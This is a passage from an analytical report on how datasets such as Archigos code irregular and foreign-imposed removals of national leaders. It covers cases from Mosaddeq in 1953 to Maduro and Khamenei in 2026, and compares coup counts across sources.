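
| | Years with an irregular transition | Years without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity transition to democracy | 9 | 107 | 116 |
| Polity transition to autocracy | 6 | 68 | 74 |
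| No Polity transition | 230 | 11,476 | 11,706 |
| Total | 245 | 11,651 | 11,896 |

There were 245 irregular transitions and 190 moves between democracy and autocracy, but only 15 years had both. The overlap is small because a country can remain autocratic after an irregular transition, as Iran did. Its Polity score rose from −10 before the revolution to −6 after 1981, still far below the threshold for democracy. Cuba's score moved even less.

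The small overlap somewhat exaggerates how separate the two kinds of change are. If they were unrelated, about four years would contain both by chance, but 15 do. The comparison also misses connected changes that fall in different years. Portuguese officers overthrew Caetano in 1974, but Goemans and colleagues' list of democratic transitions dates Portugal's to April 1976. Paraguay's dictator Alfredo Stroessner fell to a coup in 1989, and the list dates that country's transition to 1992. In both countries, the coup began a process that ended in democracy.

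The total of 245 also wrongly counts some reshuffles within juntas that stayed in power. Goemans and colleagues label 32 exits since 1919 as internal power struggles. Even if all 32 produced irregular transitions, they would make up only about 13% of the total, though other coups may also have replaced a leader without replacing the ruling group.

An alternative is to look for large changes in policy or institutions. Goemans and colleagues object that this requires judging in hindsight which changes were important, and that the same rulers can change course. Many leaders who imposed central planning later privatised industry. Institutions can also change without a new group taking over, as when President Plutarco Elías Calles of Mexico founded a ruling party to stop factions from fighting over power.

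Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) record the start and end dates of autocratic regimes directly instead of inferring them from leader changes. They also record how each regime collapsed and how violent the transition was. They show that using Archigos leader changes as a stand-in for regime change can alter a study's results. This is a strong objection to counting every new leader as a new regime, but it applies less to the paired test, which correctly finds no regime change after Sadat's death. Their data cover dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, and for those cases the direct dates are still better for studying regimes. The paired test is more useful for the seven decades before 1946.

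## Who carries out an irregular removal

Irregular exits include presidents arrested by soldiers, dictators who flee from rebels and prime ministers killed by lone attackers. Goemans and colleagues distinguish these cases with the detailed exit code, which covers leaders who lost power after 1918. As of 2009, they had not yet assigned the code to 148 earlier leaders with irregular exits.

### The detailed codes

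The table gives one case for each code. The codes for these cases, and for Egypt, Madagascar and Comoros below, are based on the published definitions and are not official Archigos codes.

| Who removed the leader | Case |
|---|---|
| Popular protest | Askar Akayev, Kyrgyzstan, 24 March 2005: demonstrators marched on his offices and he fled to Russia |
| Rebels | Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire, May 1997: Laurent Kabila's rebels took the capital |
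| The military | Amadou Toumani Touré, Mali, March 2012: mutinous soldiers seized the presidential palace |
| Other government actors | Khalifa Al Thani, Qatar, 27 June 1995: his son, the crown prince, took power while he was abroad |
| A power struggle inside the military | Roberto Levingston, Argentina, March 1971: the junta that had appointed him removed him |
| An assassin without support | Hendrik Verwoerd, South Africa, 6 September 1966: a parliamentary messenger stabbed him |
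| Threat or use of foreign force | Saddam Hussein, Iraq, 9 April 2003: US and British forces captured Baghdad |
| Other | Ali Soilih, Comoros, May 1978: mercenaries overthrew him |

The power-struggle code applies only if the junta survives, as it did when it replaced Viola. The assassination code does not fit Sadat, because his killers belonged to an organised group.

Removals by protesters, rebels, soldiers and other government actors each have two codes, depending on whether the domestic group that removed the leader had foreign support. Mobutu's exit belongs under rebels with foreign support because Rwandan troops fought alongside Kabila's men, but it is still an irregular exit rather than a foreign-imposed one. Goemans and colleagues do not say how much help counts as support, or whether money alone is enough.

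The foreign-support marker can affect which cases a study includes. In *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu (2024) counts removals by soldiers and other government actors as coups only if they are coded as having no foreign support. The United States had worked for years against Chile's president, Salvador Allende, before his overthrow in 1973, one of the best-known coups of the twentieth century. If coders marked his exit as having foreign support, Zhu's rule would exclude it.

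### When crowds, soldiers and rebels act together

Version 4.1, the University of Rochester release, has only one detailed code for each leader spell. Goemans and colleagues do not say which group takes priority when several took part in a removal.

How mixed cases are coded matters most for protests and coups. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, studied 45 irregular changes of leader between March 2001 and March 2014, using the Archigos dataset and their own update of it. They attributed 35% to classic military coups and 38% to mass protest. These shares are so close that recoding a few mixed cases could change which of the two looks more common.

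Coders can sensibly choose by asking who took the step that ended the leader's hold on power. In Ivory Coast in April 2011, rebels captured President Laurent Gbagbo with some help from French forces, so the code is rebels with foreign support. Other cases remain ambiguous. The head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee at dinner in October 1979. "Other government actor" seems the better code, but a coder who thought he had acted alone could choose the assassination code. In Qatar, the crown prince who deposed his father also commanded the armed forces, so the military code is defensible.

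The protest code is particularly hard to apply because crowds rarely remove a leader physically. Beger and colleagues treat the February 2012 resignation of Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, as irregular because he was under pressure from protesters. This standard seems too broad, since prime ministers are allowed to resign and there is little sign that anyone would have forced Boc out illegally if he had stayed.

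Soldiers can also influence a regular exit, but their role then does not appear in the detailed code. President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal lost his bid for a third term in 2012. According to the Texas National Security Review's *The Military and Mass Protests in Africa*, the army had told him it would not support him if he defied the result. Wade conceded, so his exit counts as an ordinary election defeat.

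### Egypt, July 2013

Mohamed Morsi, a member of the Muslim Brotherhood, became president of Egypt on 30 June 2012. UCDP's *Opponents of Morsi* describes his election as the country's first competitive presidential vote, recognised by other countries as free and fair. A year later, a movement called Tamarod, Arabic for "rebel", brought huge crowds onto the streets to demand his removal.

The defence minister, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, had warned in May against looking to the army for a solution, saying "This army is a fire" (FPRI, *Playing With Fire*, 2014). On 1 July the army gave the politicians 48 hours to settle the crisis. On 3 July Sisi had Morsi arrested, suspended the constitution and named the head of the constitutional court as interim president.

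Morsi's removal is best coded as military, because he refused to resign and soldiers, unlike the protesters, had the means to force him out. Those who call it a popular revolution point to the size of the crowds, and Sisi said that the army had stepped in because it feared civil war.

The foreign-support marker is less certain. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait promised Egypt's new rulers $12 billion within days of the removal, but rewarding it afterwards doesn't count as helping to carry it out. Recordings leaked in 2015 suggested that Emirati money had reached an account for Tamarod. If the recordings are authentic, "with foreign support" would be a reasonable code, but otherwise it should be "without".

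The military code omits the uprising, which affected what kind of coup this was. Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, identified 77 mass uprisings against non-democratic governments between 1945 and 2014. To qualify, protests had to:

- involve more than 50,000 people or 3% of the population;
- last at least a week, unless the ruler resigned or violent repression ended them sooner;
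- draw in more than one social group;
- target the ruler.

Soldiers attempted coups in 22 of these uprisings and succeeded every time. Koehler and Albrecht found that senior officers usually led such coups and removed the ruler to protect the existing order and their own place in it. Sisi, who headed the armed forces, fits that description. Amadou Sanogo, who led the 2012 coup in Mali, was a captain, yet both removals get the same code.

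Koehler and Albrecht's inclusion of Morsi is debatable, because they study only non-democratic governments and he had won a free election. The Polity scores offer some support for including him, since the Center for Systemic Peace's *Egypt* codes almost his whole presidency, from August 2012 to 3 July 2013, as a period of transition.

The protest code would lose more information, because it would hide the fact that the army had taken control. The label also mattered outside research, because US law bars direct aid to governments whose leaders were overthrown in a military coup, although officials can consider a national security waiver (Council on Foreign Relations, *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*). The Obama administration avoided deciding whether Morsi's removal was a coup.

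### Madagascar, October 2025

The Archigos data end a decade before President Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar lost power. Youth-led protests began on 25 September 2025. On 11 October an elite army unit, CAPSAT, joined the protesters and announced that its soldiers would "refuse orders to shoot" at them. The Standard's *The Madagascar colonel who sent the president fleeing and took power* (2025) calls this the turning point. Rajoelina fled the country that weekend.

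Tilton (2025) reported in *Military says it's seized power in Madagascar* that on 14 October Rajoelina tried to dissolve parliament, which voted to impeach him for abandoning his post. CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced the same day that the army had taken power. Randrianirina became president on 17 October.

Accounts differ on whether the vote or the announcement came first. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Randrianirina spoke minutes after the vote, and International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025) gives the same order. DW (2025) puts his announcement before the vote. The evidence better supports the vote coming first, and one could then argue that parliament had already removed the president lawfully, which would make the exit regular. That argument is weak, because parliament declared the office vacant after Rajoelina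 had abandoned it, and he abandoned it only after soldiers mutinied against him.

Choosing between protest and the military as the code for Rajoelina's exit is harder than it was for Egypt, because no soldier arrested him. But he had withstood more than two weeks of protests and fled within days of the mutiny, and the mutiny's leader then replaced him, so the best code is the military without foreign support. A French military aircraft reportedly flew Rajoelina out, but rescuing a leader does not count as foreign support for his removal.

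With this code, a count of leaders brought down by protest would omit Rajoelina, even though the mutiny grew out of the demonstrations. Coding his removal as protest would instead omit an army takeover from a count of coups. Recording the setting separately, as Koehler and Albrecht do, would avoid both problems.

### Coups and other ousters in the Center for Systemic Peace data

The Center for Systemic Peace separates coups from other forced removals. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, define a coup as a forceful seizure of power by a faction of the country's own elite that substantially changes its leadership and policies. Besides self-coups, they list four kinds of event that do not count as coups:

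- **Ouster by foreign forces:** an invading army takes the lead in removing the ruler, as Tanzania's did with Idi Amin in Uganda in April 1979.
- **Ouster by rebels:** rebels defeat the ruler's forces, as the Rwandan Patriotic Front did in July 1994.
- **Assassination:** someone outside the ruling elite kills the leader, as in the shooting of John F. Kennedy in November 1963.
- **Coerced resignation:** a leader gives way after poor performance or a loss of authority, amid public discontent. Nixon is on this list.

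The data include only countries whose populations passed 500,000, so the US invasion of Grenada in 1983 is absent.

A coup counts as successful only if the new ruler exercises effective authority for at least a month. Archigos has no such minimum and includes some leaders who held power for less than a day. In April 2002, Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez, and the businessman Pedro Carmona ruled for about two days before loyal soldiers restored Chávez. This was a failed coup under the month rule, but under the Archigos rules Chávez had an irregular exit and then began a new spell in power. The month rule suits research on which coups last, but someone studying how often rulers lose control would want to count Chávez's removal.

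Marshall and Marshall evidently regard Morsi's removal as a coup, since it appears on none of the lists of events that are not coups. Their codebook ends before Rajoelina lost power, but his removal also appears to meet their definition, and Randrianirina was still president a month later.

In Madagascar's previous upheaval, in March 2009, soldiers refused to confront protesters led by Rajoelina, and President Marc Ravalomanana resigned. Marshall and Marshall call this a coerced resignation, while DW describes it as a coup in which CAPSAT played a part. One possible reason for treating 2025 differently is that an officer kept power for himself, whereas in 2009 the military handed it to Rajoelina.

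The category of coerced resignation is too broad to be very useful. Marshall and Marshall say that these exits do not substantively change a regime's leadership, yet the category includes the shah of Iran in 1979 and the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, whom a firing squad shot after he fled Bucharest in 1989. Koehler and Albrecht count Ceaușescu's fall as a coup, along with Mubarak's in 2011 and that of Burkina Faso's president, Blaise Compaoré, in 2014. Marshall and Marshall list all three as resignations. Studies of coups could therefore reach different conclusions about what happens when soldiers abandon a ruler during an uprising, depending on which dataset they use.

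### Companies, parties and private armies

None of the detailed Archigos codes names a company, a party machine or a private armed force.

The gap is smallest for parties. Party bosses who hold state posts could count as other government actors, and many removals by parties follow the rules. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee had the formal power to replace Nikita Khrushchev as party leader in October 1964, so his exit was arguably regular. But an exit coded as regular can also involve a powerful person outside government whose role the code doesn't record. When Georgia's prime minister, Giorgi Kvirikashvili, resigned in June 2018, Marshall and Marshall noted that he had apparently lost the support of Bidzina Ivanishvili, the billionaire founder of the ruling party.

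Private armed forces are harder to classify. In May 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in Comoros with a few dozen men, overthrew President Ali Soilih and restored his predecessor, Ahmed Abdallah. Denard's men were neither a domestic rebel movement nor the army of another state, so "other" is the best available code. It does not show how important they became to the government, whose presidential guard they ran for more than a decade.

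Forces that work closely with the state are also hard to classify. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), which uses its own coup data, does not count members of allied warlord groups as military unless they have a publicly known rank. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company funded largely by the state, marched towards Moscow in June 2023 and then turned back. If it had overthrown Putin, coders could have argued for classifying it as rebels, the military or "other".

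The residual code lets coders give every irregular exit a detailed code, and the case descriptions can explain the unusual ones, but the code is much less useful for research. In 2009 it covered 13 leaders, eight removed by domestic actors and five by foreign actors, so the code alone does not show whether a removal was domestic or foreign. Coders may also choose the nearest named group instead. If a company paid rebels to overthrow a president, they might use the rebel code, which would not show the company's role. A second field for whoever financed or commanded the removal would preserve that information without changing any existing code.

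## When a removal counts as the work of a foreign state

Only direct intervention counts as foreign removal, so a coup that a foreign government secretly plans and local forces carry out is an irregular exit. Goemans and colleagues give the removals of Salvador Allende in Chile and Mohammad Mosaddeq in Iran as examples.

The rule for entries is just as narrow, and coders judge entries separately from removals because a state can remove a ruler without choosing the next one. The 2009 data contain 72 foreign removals but only 41 foreign-imposed entries, so at least 31 removals did not lead directly to an imposed successor. In some of these cases the country may have lost its independence.

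Invasion is only one example of direct intervention, so some cases are borderline. In November 2001, US aircraft bombed the Taliban while Afghan opposition fighters took Kabul. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015) lists this as an invasion by foreign forces. An Archigos coder could likewise code it as foreign removal, or as removal by rebels with foreign support, the code that fits Mobutu's fall. Foreign removal seems the better code for Afghanistan because the United States was openly fighting the war.

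### Iran, 1953

Mosaddeq became prime minister on 29 April 1951, and Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry two days later. Britain responded with economic sanctions, military manoeuvres and repeated attempts to replace him, according to Mark Gasiorowski's *Coup d’Etat of 1332 Š./1953* in Encyclopaedia Iranica. Two British-backed candidates failed, the second after an uprising in Mosaddeq's favour in July 1952. Britain then backed a retired general, Fazlollah Zahedi. In October Mosaddeq's government arrested several of Zahedi's supporters and broke off relations with Britain.

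British intelligence asked Washington for help. The Truman administration refused to take part, but on 3 February 1953, two weeks after Dwight Eisenhower's inauguration, American and British officials agreed to overthrow Mosaddeq and install Zahedi. The CIA would run the operation, code-named AJAX, under Kermit Roosevelt, and the British would lend their Iranian agents.

That summer the CIA planted newspaper articles, spread rumours and paid small parties to demonstrate against Mosaddeq. Its officers drafted two royal decrees, one dismissing him and one appointing Zahedi. The shah resisted for weeks before signing them.

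The plan failed at first. Mosaddeq had learned of the plot, and his side arrested the commander of the shah's guard when he delivered the dismissal on the night of 15 August. The shah fled to Baghdad and then Rome, Zahedi hid in a CIA safe house, and Roosevelt planned to fly out with Zahedi and several of their allies if necessary.

Roosevelt's team then improvised, publicising the decrees and hiring crowds to pose as members of the communist Tudeh party. The crowds marched through Tehran on 17 and 18 August, joined by many real Tudeh members, and spread fear of a communist takeover. Mosaddeq asked his own supporters to stay off the streets.

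On 19 August a crowd, apparently paid by the CIA, marched through the capital carrying clubs. Police, soldiers and alarmed citizens joined it. An army unit seized the radio station, and a tank unit collected Zahedi from the safe house and attacked Mosaddeq's home. Mosaddeq surrendered the next day, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison for treason.

Iranian soldiers forced Mosaddeq out, so his exit is irregular. Under the published definitions, the detailed code that fits best is removal by the military with foreign support. The shah had signed a decree dismissing him, but this does not make the exit regular, as a defender of the coup could argue, because Mosaddeq ignored the decree and gave up only after tanks attacked his house. If he had obeyed the decree on 15 August, coders could plausibly have called his exit regular, even though CIA officers had written it.

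Iran's previous change of ruler under foreign pressure had been much more open. Soviet and British troops invaded in 1941, and Reza Shah abdicated in favour of his son after three days of resistance, which the CIA's internal history calls futile (National Security Archive, *Battle for Iran*, 2014). He signed the abdication himself, but the invading armies had left him little choice, so his exit is better coded as foreign-imposed.

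### What the rule gains and loses

The main advantage of the Archigos rule is that coders only need to establish who carried out the removal, which is usually clear at the time. Anyone in Tehran could see Iranian tanks attacking Mosaddeq's house. The American role took decades to document:

- **1989:** the State Department published its official volume of documents on Iran for 1951 to 1954. It contained nothing on the coup operation, as *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) notes.
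- **2000:** the New York Times published an internal CIA history written in 1954.
- **2013:** newly released documents formally acknowledged the CIA's role for the first time. One described the coup as "carried out under CIA direction", according to National Security Archive's *CIA documents acknowledge its role in Iran's 1953 coup*.
- **2017:** the State Department's Office of the Historian published a second volume to fill the gaps in the first.

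Britain was still trying to keep its part in the coup secret long afterwards. The National Security Archive's *Have the British Been Meddling with the FRUS Retrospective Volume on 1953?* describes British efforts to keep "very embarrassing" information out of the official American history.

If the main code depended on who was behind a removal, coders might have had to revise it as these files came out. The data would also depend on which governments open their archives, so American operations would probably look more common relative to those of more secretive states. Even American records are incomplete. MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000) reports that the CIA destroyed almost all its files on the coup.

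Better records would not settle every argument about responsibility. MERIP concludes from the CIA's 1954 history that the agency planned and executed the coup in Iran with some British help, and that it was not a "national uprising". Other writers, including Darioush Bayandor and Ray Takeyh, give the clergy a larger part, but a reviewer in Jadaliyya thinks they greatly overstate it. A later CIA history, released by the National Security Archive (2017), has a section on whether the agency's role has been exaggerated.

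There is some reason to doubt that the 1953 coup in Iran was the work of a foreign state, since the original plan collapsed and its success four days later depended on Iranian officers changing sides. But the CIA had drafted the decrees, hired crowds to pose as Tudeh supporters and hidden the general who took over. Without the CIA, the coup probably would not have happened that week. Under the Archigos rule, coders don't have to decide how much foreign help makes a coup foreign.

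But a count of foreign-imposed exits under this rule greatly understates how often powerful states help to remove rulers. It omits Mosaddeq and Allende, and would also omit Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala, whom a CIA-backed force helped to topple in 1954. These omissions are unlikely to be random, because governments have most reason to work through local people when removing a ruler openly would harm their own interests. The omitted cases are also counted as irregular exits, which can make a country's domestic politics look more unstable than they were.

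The detailed code recovers some of this information by marking irregular removals that had foreign support, but only 4 of the 260 removals by soldiers in the 2009 data carry that mark. If the removals of Mosaddeq and Allende are both marked, they make up half of the total. Four seems too few for a period that includes the whole Cold War, and coders probably missed cases because they depend on the same slow release of evidence. Downes's wider category of foreign-imposed regime change, which includes covert operations, is better for studying foreign interference.

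### Maduro and Rodríguez

Archigos has no codes for 2026, so this report applies its published rules to Venezuela and Iran. On 3 January, US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York. This was a foreign-imposed exit because American forces removed him themselves. The operation lasted only a few hours and US forces did not occupy the country, but this does not affect the coding.

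Archigos coders would only need to know that Maduro had been exercising power, not whether he was lawfully president. His elections in 2018 and 2024 drew wide condemnation, and Goemans expects American judges to have to decide whether he counts as a head of state, according to the University of Rochester's *After Maduro's capture, what comes next for Venezuela?*

The entry of Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, is harder to code. Venezuela's constitution lets the vice president fill in for an absent president for up to 90 days, and the National Assembly can extend this by another 90, as MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) explains. A vice president who takes over after an irregular removal is coded as having a regular entry, and it makes sense to code one who takes over after a foreign removal the same way.

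Rodríguez's close relationship with Washington is an argument for calling her entry imposed. In March President Trump said that she was "doing a great job working with us" and announced formal recognition of her government (Pires Alves, *Regime change in Venezuela*). In September she appeared beside the US energy secretary, who had come to Caracas to sign oil agreements (Guevara 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez Comments on Potential Presidential Elections in Venezuela*). The Venezuelan journalist Espinoza calls her government a "gobierno tutelado", a government under tutelage (2026, *Crecen las presiones por elecciones presidenciales tras ocho meses de gobierno tutelado*).

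This is good evidence of American influence over Rodríguez, but it doesn't show that the United States installed her. Panama in 1989 is a clearer case of imposition. Guillermo Endara, widely believed to have won that year's annulled election, took the oath on a US military base while the invasion was under way. Rodríguez was already next in line, so regular is the better code for her entry. Even proof that American officials had privately favoured her before the raid might not change that code, because the entry rule excludes indirect influence. Like the exit rule in 1953, it can leave an important foreign role out of the main code.

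There is also some evidence that Rodríguez exercises power herself. She and her brother Jorge, who heads the National Assembly, have pushed aside several of Maduro's old allies. Vladimir Padrino López, the defence minister for eleven years, now runs the agriculture ministry. Panama's nominal president lost his job when he tried to dismiss Noriega, who controlled the army. Rodríguez may have had American backing, but she did move a powerful military figure and stay in office.

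Her 180 days were due to end on 3 July, and trade unions called protests that day against what they considered a usurpation of power. She was still acting president on 29 October, when she promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*). Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) reports that she ruled out holding them soon. Even if she has overstayed her legal term, the code for her entry would not change, because it describes only how she took office.

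### Ali and Mojtaba Khamenei

A strike on a meeting of senior officials in Tehran killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February, in the first hour of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Further strikes killed much of the country's political and military elite, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026).

Two Archigos rules appear to conflict here, because Goemans and colleagues code assassinations as irregular but direct removal by another state as foreign-imposed. Foreign-imposed is the better code, since the armed forces of other states killed the leader in a war. The attack was a targeted killing and no invading army overthrew the government, which could support coding the exit as irregular, but the code concerns the fall of the leader, not the government. Coding the exit as foreign-imposed also does not require coders to establish which of the two countries fired the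 fatal weapon.

Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader under the constitution, selected the late leader's son Mojtaba in early March, according to Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026). His entry is best coded as regular, because there is no sign that the United States or Israel installed him or even wanted him to succeed the father they had just killed.

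The table compares these cases with earlier ones. Only the code for Mosaddeq's exit comes directly from the article by Goemans and colleagues; the others are based on their rules.

| Leader removed | Who carried out the removal | Exit | Successor | Successor's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reza Shah, Iran, 1941 | British and Soviet troops | Foreign-imposed | His son | Regular |
| Mosaddeq, Iran, 1953 | Iranian soldiers, with CIA direction | Irregular | Zahedi | Irregular |
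| Noriega, Panama, 1989 | US troops | Foreign-imposed | Endara | Imposed |
| Maduro, Venezuela, 2026 | US forces | Foreign-imposed | His vice president | Regular |
| Ali Khamenei, Iran, 2026 | US and Israeli forces | Foreign-imposed | His son | Regular |

The test for a change of ruling group requires an irregular exit followed by an irregular entry. Read literally, it excludes Endara replacing Noriega in Panama, because Noriega's exit and Endara's entry are both coded as foreign. Researchers can fix this by also counting a foreign-imposed exit followed by an imposed entry. With this change, Panama counts as having a new ruling group, but Venezuela and Iran in 2026 do not.

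### Was Venezuela regime change?

Political scientists who commented on Venezuela mostly agreed with the result of the revised test. Goemans said that removing one leader "doesn't change the apparatus of the state", and saw no reason to expect the military that had propped up Maduro to give up power. Downes thought the operation might be more a decapitation than a full regime change, according to a CNN report excerpted in Defense Priorities' *Trump’s new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026).

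Latham (2026), in *Why whatever’s happening in Venezuela isn’t ‘regime change’*, reserves "regime change" for attempts by outsiders to transform how a country is governed. Iraq in 2003 qualifies because the ban on senior members of Saddam Hussein's party went well beyond removing Saddam. Replacing Maduro with his deputy does not qualify, although Latham does not rule out regime change later. Two months after the raid, Pires Alves wrote that "the Maduro regime persists – just without Maduro", but thought that American pressure might eventually produce a flawed democracy.

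These judgements are compatible with coding Maduro's exit as foreign-imposed, because that code covers how a leader fell, not what happened to the regime. They depend, however, on how a regime is defined. Latham's description still fits because the same party governs and there is no date for an election. Someone who defines a regime by who holds the top posts could see more change, because many of Maduro's old allies have lost influence.

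Trump claimed in March that the war had achieved "regime change" in Iran too. The number of senior officials killed gives the claim some support, but Iran quickly replaced them and kept fighting until a June deal to halt the conflict. The office of supreme leader also survived. Mojtaba Khamenei still held it on 2 December, according to *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei's Religious Credentials* (Oghbai, 2026), an article published by an opposition group.

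It is less clear how much power the office still has. On 8 August an Iranian news agency released a video of Khamenei talking to people around him, but did not say when or where it was filmed. South China Morning Post's *Mojtaba Khamenei’s absence signals shifting role for Iran leader* (2026) interpreted his absence from public view as a sign that the leader's role was changing. If military commanders now make the decisions his father used to make, the war may have changed how Iran is governed, even though the succession followed the rules.

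## How often each kind of exit has happened since 1875

Foreign forces removed two national rulers in the first two months of 2026, but such removals have been rare. In 2009 Goemans and colleagues published counts covering 3,025 spells in office between 1875 and 2004. About a fifth of the leaders who left office did so irregularly, and another state directly removed only one in forty. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from their figures.

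| Kind of exit | Leaders | Share of all 3,025 spells | Share of 2,853 known exits | Exits per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,955 | 64.6% | 68.5% | 15.5 |
| Death, illness or suicide | 249 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 2.0 |
| Irregular | 577 | 19.1% | 20.2% | 4.6 |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| Still in office | 169 | 5.6% | – | – |
| Unknown | 3 | 0.1% | – | – |

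The published percentages are shares of all 3,025 spells, including those of 169 leaders who were still in office. This understates the share of every kind of exit. Excluding those leaders and the three unknown exits raises the irregular share from 19.1% to 20.2%.

Dropping sitting leaders creates a smaller bias of its own. A ruler who lasts thirty years is more likely to be in office on the final day of the data than one who lasts six months, so the remaining exits overrepresent short periods in power. Calculating exits per year of rule avoids this. Leaders in the data spent an average of 1,523 days in office, or about 12,600 years in total, including the time sitting leaders had already served. The 577 irregular exits therefore amount to 4.6 for every 100 years of rule. The true rate is slightly higher, because the total includes years before 1875 for leaders already in power when the coverage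 began.

An exit type's share of all exits and its rate per year can give different impressions of how common it is. Alfredo Stroessner ruled Paraguay from 1954 until a coup in 1989, which counts as one irregular exit. Italy changed prime minister more than twenty times in the same period. In the two countries combined, fewer than one exit in twenty was irregular, although each country contributed the same number of years. Estimating how likely a coup is next year requires the rate.

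Entries follow a similar pattern. Of the 3,023 leaders whose manner of entry is known, 2,433 (80.5%) took office regularly and 549 (18.2%) irregularly, while another state installed 41 (1.4%). There were fewer irregular or imposed entries (590) than irregular or foreign removals (649), partly because some of the removed leaders' successors took office according to the rules.

### Who removed the leaders

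The largest row in Goemans and colleagues' table of detailed exit codes, "regular manner", is easy to misread. It contains 2,376 leaders, or 82.6% of the total, but the main table has only 1,955 regular exits. The other 421 are 249 leaders who left through death, illness or suicide, 169 who were still in office and 3 whose exits are unknown, so "no known removal" would be a better label for the row.

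The remaining rows cover 501 of the 649 irregular and foreign removals. The other 148 all happened before 1919 and had no detailed code.

| Who removed the leader | Without foreign support | With foreign support | Total | Share of 501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military | 256 | 4 | 260 | 51.9% |
| Rebels | 43 | 11 | 54 | 10.8% |
| Threat or use of foreign force | – | – | 45 | 9.0% |
| Other government actors | 39 | 3 | 42 | 8.4% |
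| A power struggle inside the military | – | – | 32 | 6.4% |
| Popular protest | 28 | 3 | 31 | 6.2% |
| An assassin without support | – | – | 24 | 4.8% |
| Other | – | – | 13 | 2.6% |

Soldiers carried out about 52% of these removals, or 58% if power struggles inside the military also count. But the table covers only 1919 to 2004. If soldiers carried out none of the 148 earlier removals, their share since 1875 would be about 40%, and if they carried out all of them, it would be about 63%. We can therefore call the military the most common remover of leaders, but we can't say that it carried out most removals since 1875.

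Domestic groups with foreign support carried out 21 removals, or about 4%. This figure is better treated as a minimum, because covert help for soldiers can stay secret for a long time. Foreign support is recorded much more often for removals by rebels, at one in five, probably because rebels' foreign help often involves bases or weapons crossing a border, which is harder to hide.

### Irregular exits have become rarer

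*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* counts 374 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, or 5.3 a year. Irregular exits were less frequent towards the end of that period. Beger and colleagues found 40 between March 2001 and December 2013, or about 3.1 a year.

The number of independent states grew greatly over the twentieth century, so the risk to each ruler fell faster than these yearly counts suggest. Beger and colleagues followed up to 168 countries, which works out to roughly 1.9 irregular exits per 100 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year, almost the same as a year of rule). The rate for 1875 to 2004 was 4.6, more than twice as high. The comparison is rough, partly because Archigos covers more countries than their study.

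Researchers could calculate rates for each decade from *Archigos Yearly Leader Turnover*, a summary of Archigos version 4.1 with 14,707 rows, each for one country in one year. It marks every year in which a country had an irregular change of leader, but not how many it had. Two coups in one year, such as Burkina Faso's in 2022 (after the data end), would therefore count once.

The mix of irregular exits has changed too. Popular protest accounts for 6% of the removals between 1919 and 2004 in the detailed table, but 38% of Beger and colleagues' cases from 2001 to 2014. The military's share fell from about half to 35%. Protest's larger share may partly reflect generous coding of cases such as Boc's resignation in Romania. But about 17 of the 45 later cases are coded as protest, so removing a few doubtful ones would leave most of the increase.

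### Why coup counts differ

Lists of coups are the best way to follow the series past 2015, but coups and irregular exits are not the same thing. Beger and colleagues compared their 40 irregular exits with a list of only 16 coups for the same years. Fifteen of the 16 were also irregular changes of leader in their data. The exception was Togo in 2005, where President Eyadéma died and the army installed his son, Faure Gnassingbé, before the legal successor could return to the country. Archigos does not code the son's entry as irregular, which seems hard to defend, since the army bypassed the rules of succession.

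The list they used comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011). Powell and Thyne still update the data, and they count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Pew Research Center (2017) used the Center for Systemic Peace's list, which has a stricter threshold of one month. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023) identifies who led each coup, including the failed ones. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers the widest range of events, including self-coups and conspiracies that never became attempts.

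| Source of the count | Period | Successful coups | Successful and failed coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, from Archigos | 1945–2015 | 246 | – |
| Pew Research Center | 1945–November 2017 | 225 | – |
| Zhu, from Powell and Thyne's data | 1950–2023 | 245 | 491 |
| Eschenauer-Engler and Herre | 1950–2020 | – | 474 |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 880 |

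Some totals in this table are close only by coincidence. The Cline Center counts 472 successful coups, while Eschenauer-Engler and Herre's 474 include failed attempts. The totals of 246 and 245 cover different years, and the 246 relies on Archigos exit codes that exclude coups with foreign support.

Agreement between lists is also weaker evidence than it seems, because compilers check their lists against each other's. The Center for Systemic Peace reconciled its list with an early version of Archigos, and in 2011 it added some cases after comparing the list with Powell and Thyne's.

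The total in a coup dataset can grow even when no new coups occur. Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2025), in *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset*, note that one update added 94 events and revised the coding of events in Brazil in 1945 and the Congo in 1968. Far fewer than 94 coups and plots had taken place since the previous update, so most of the added events must have been older. Comparing totals from before and after the update would greatly exaggerate the number of recent coups, so a trend should always be calculated from a single version of a single dataset.

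### The rise and fall of coups

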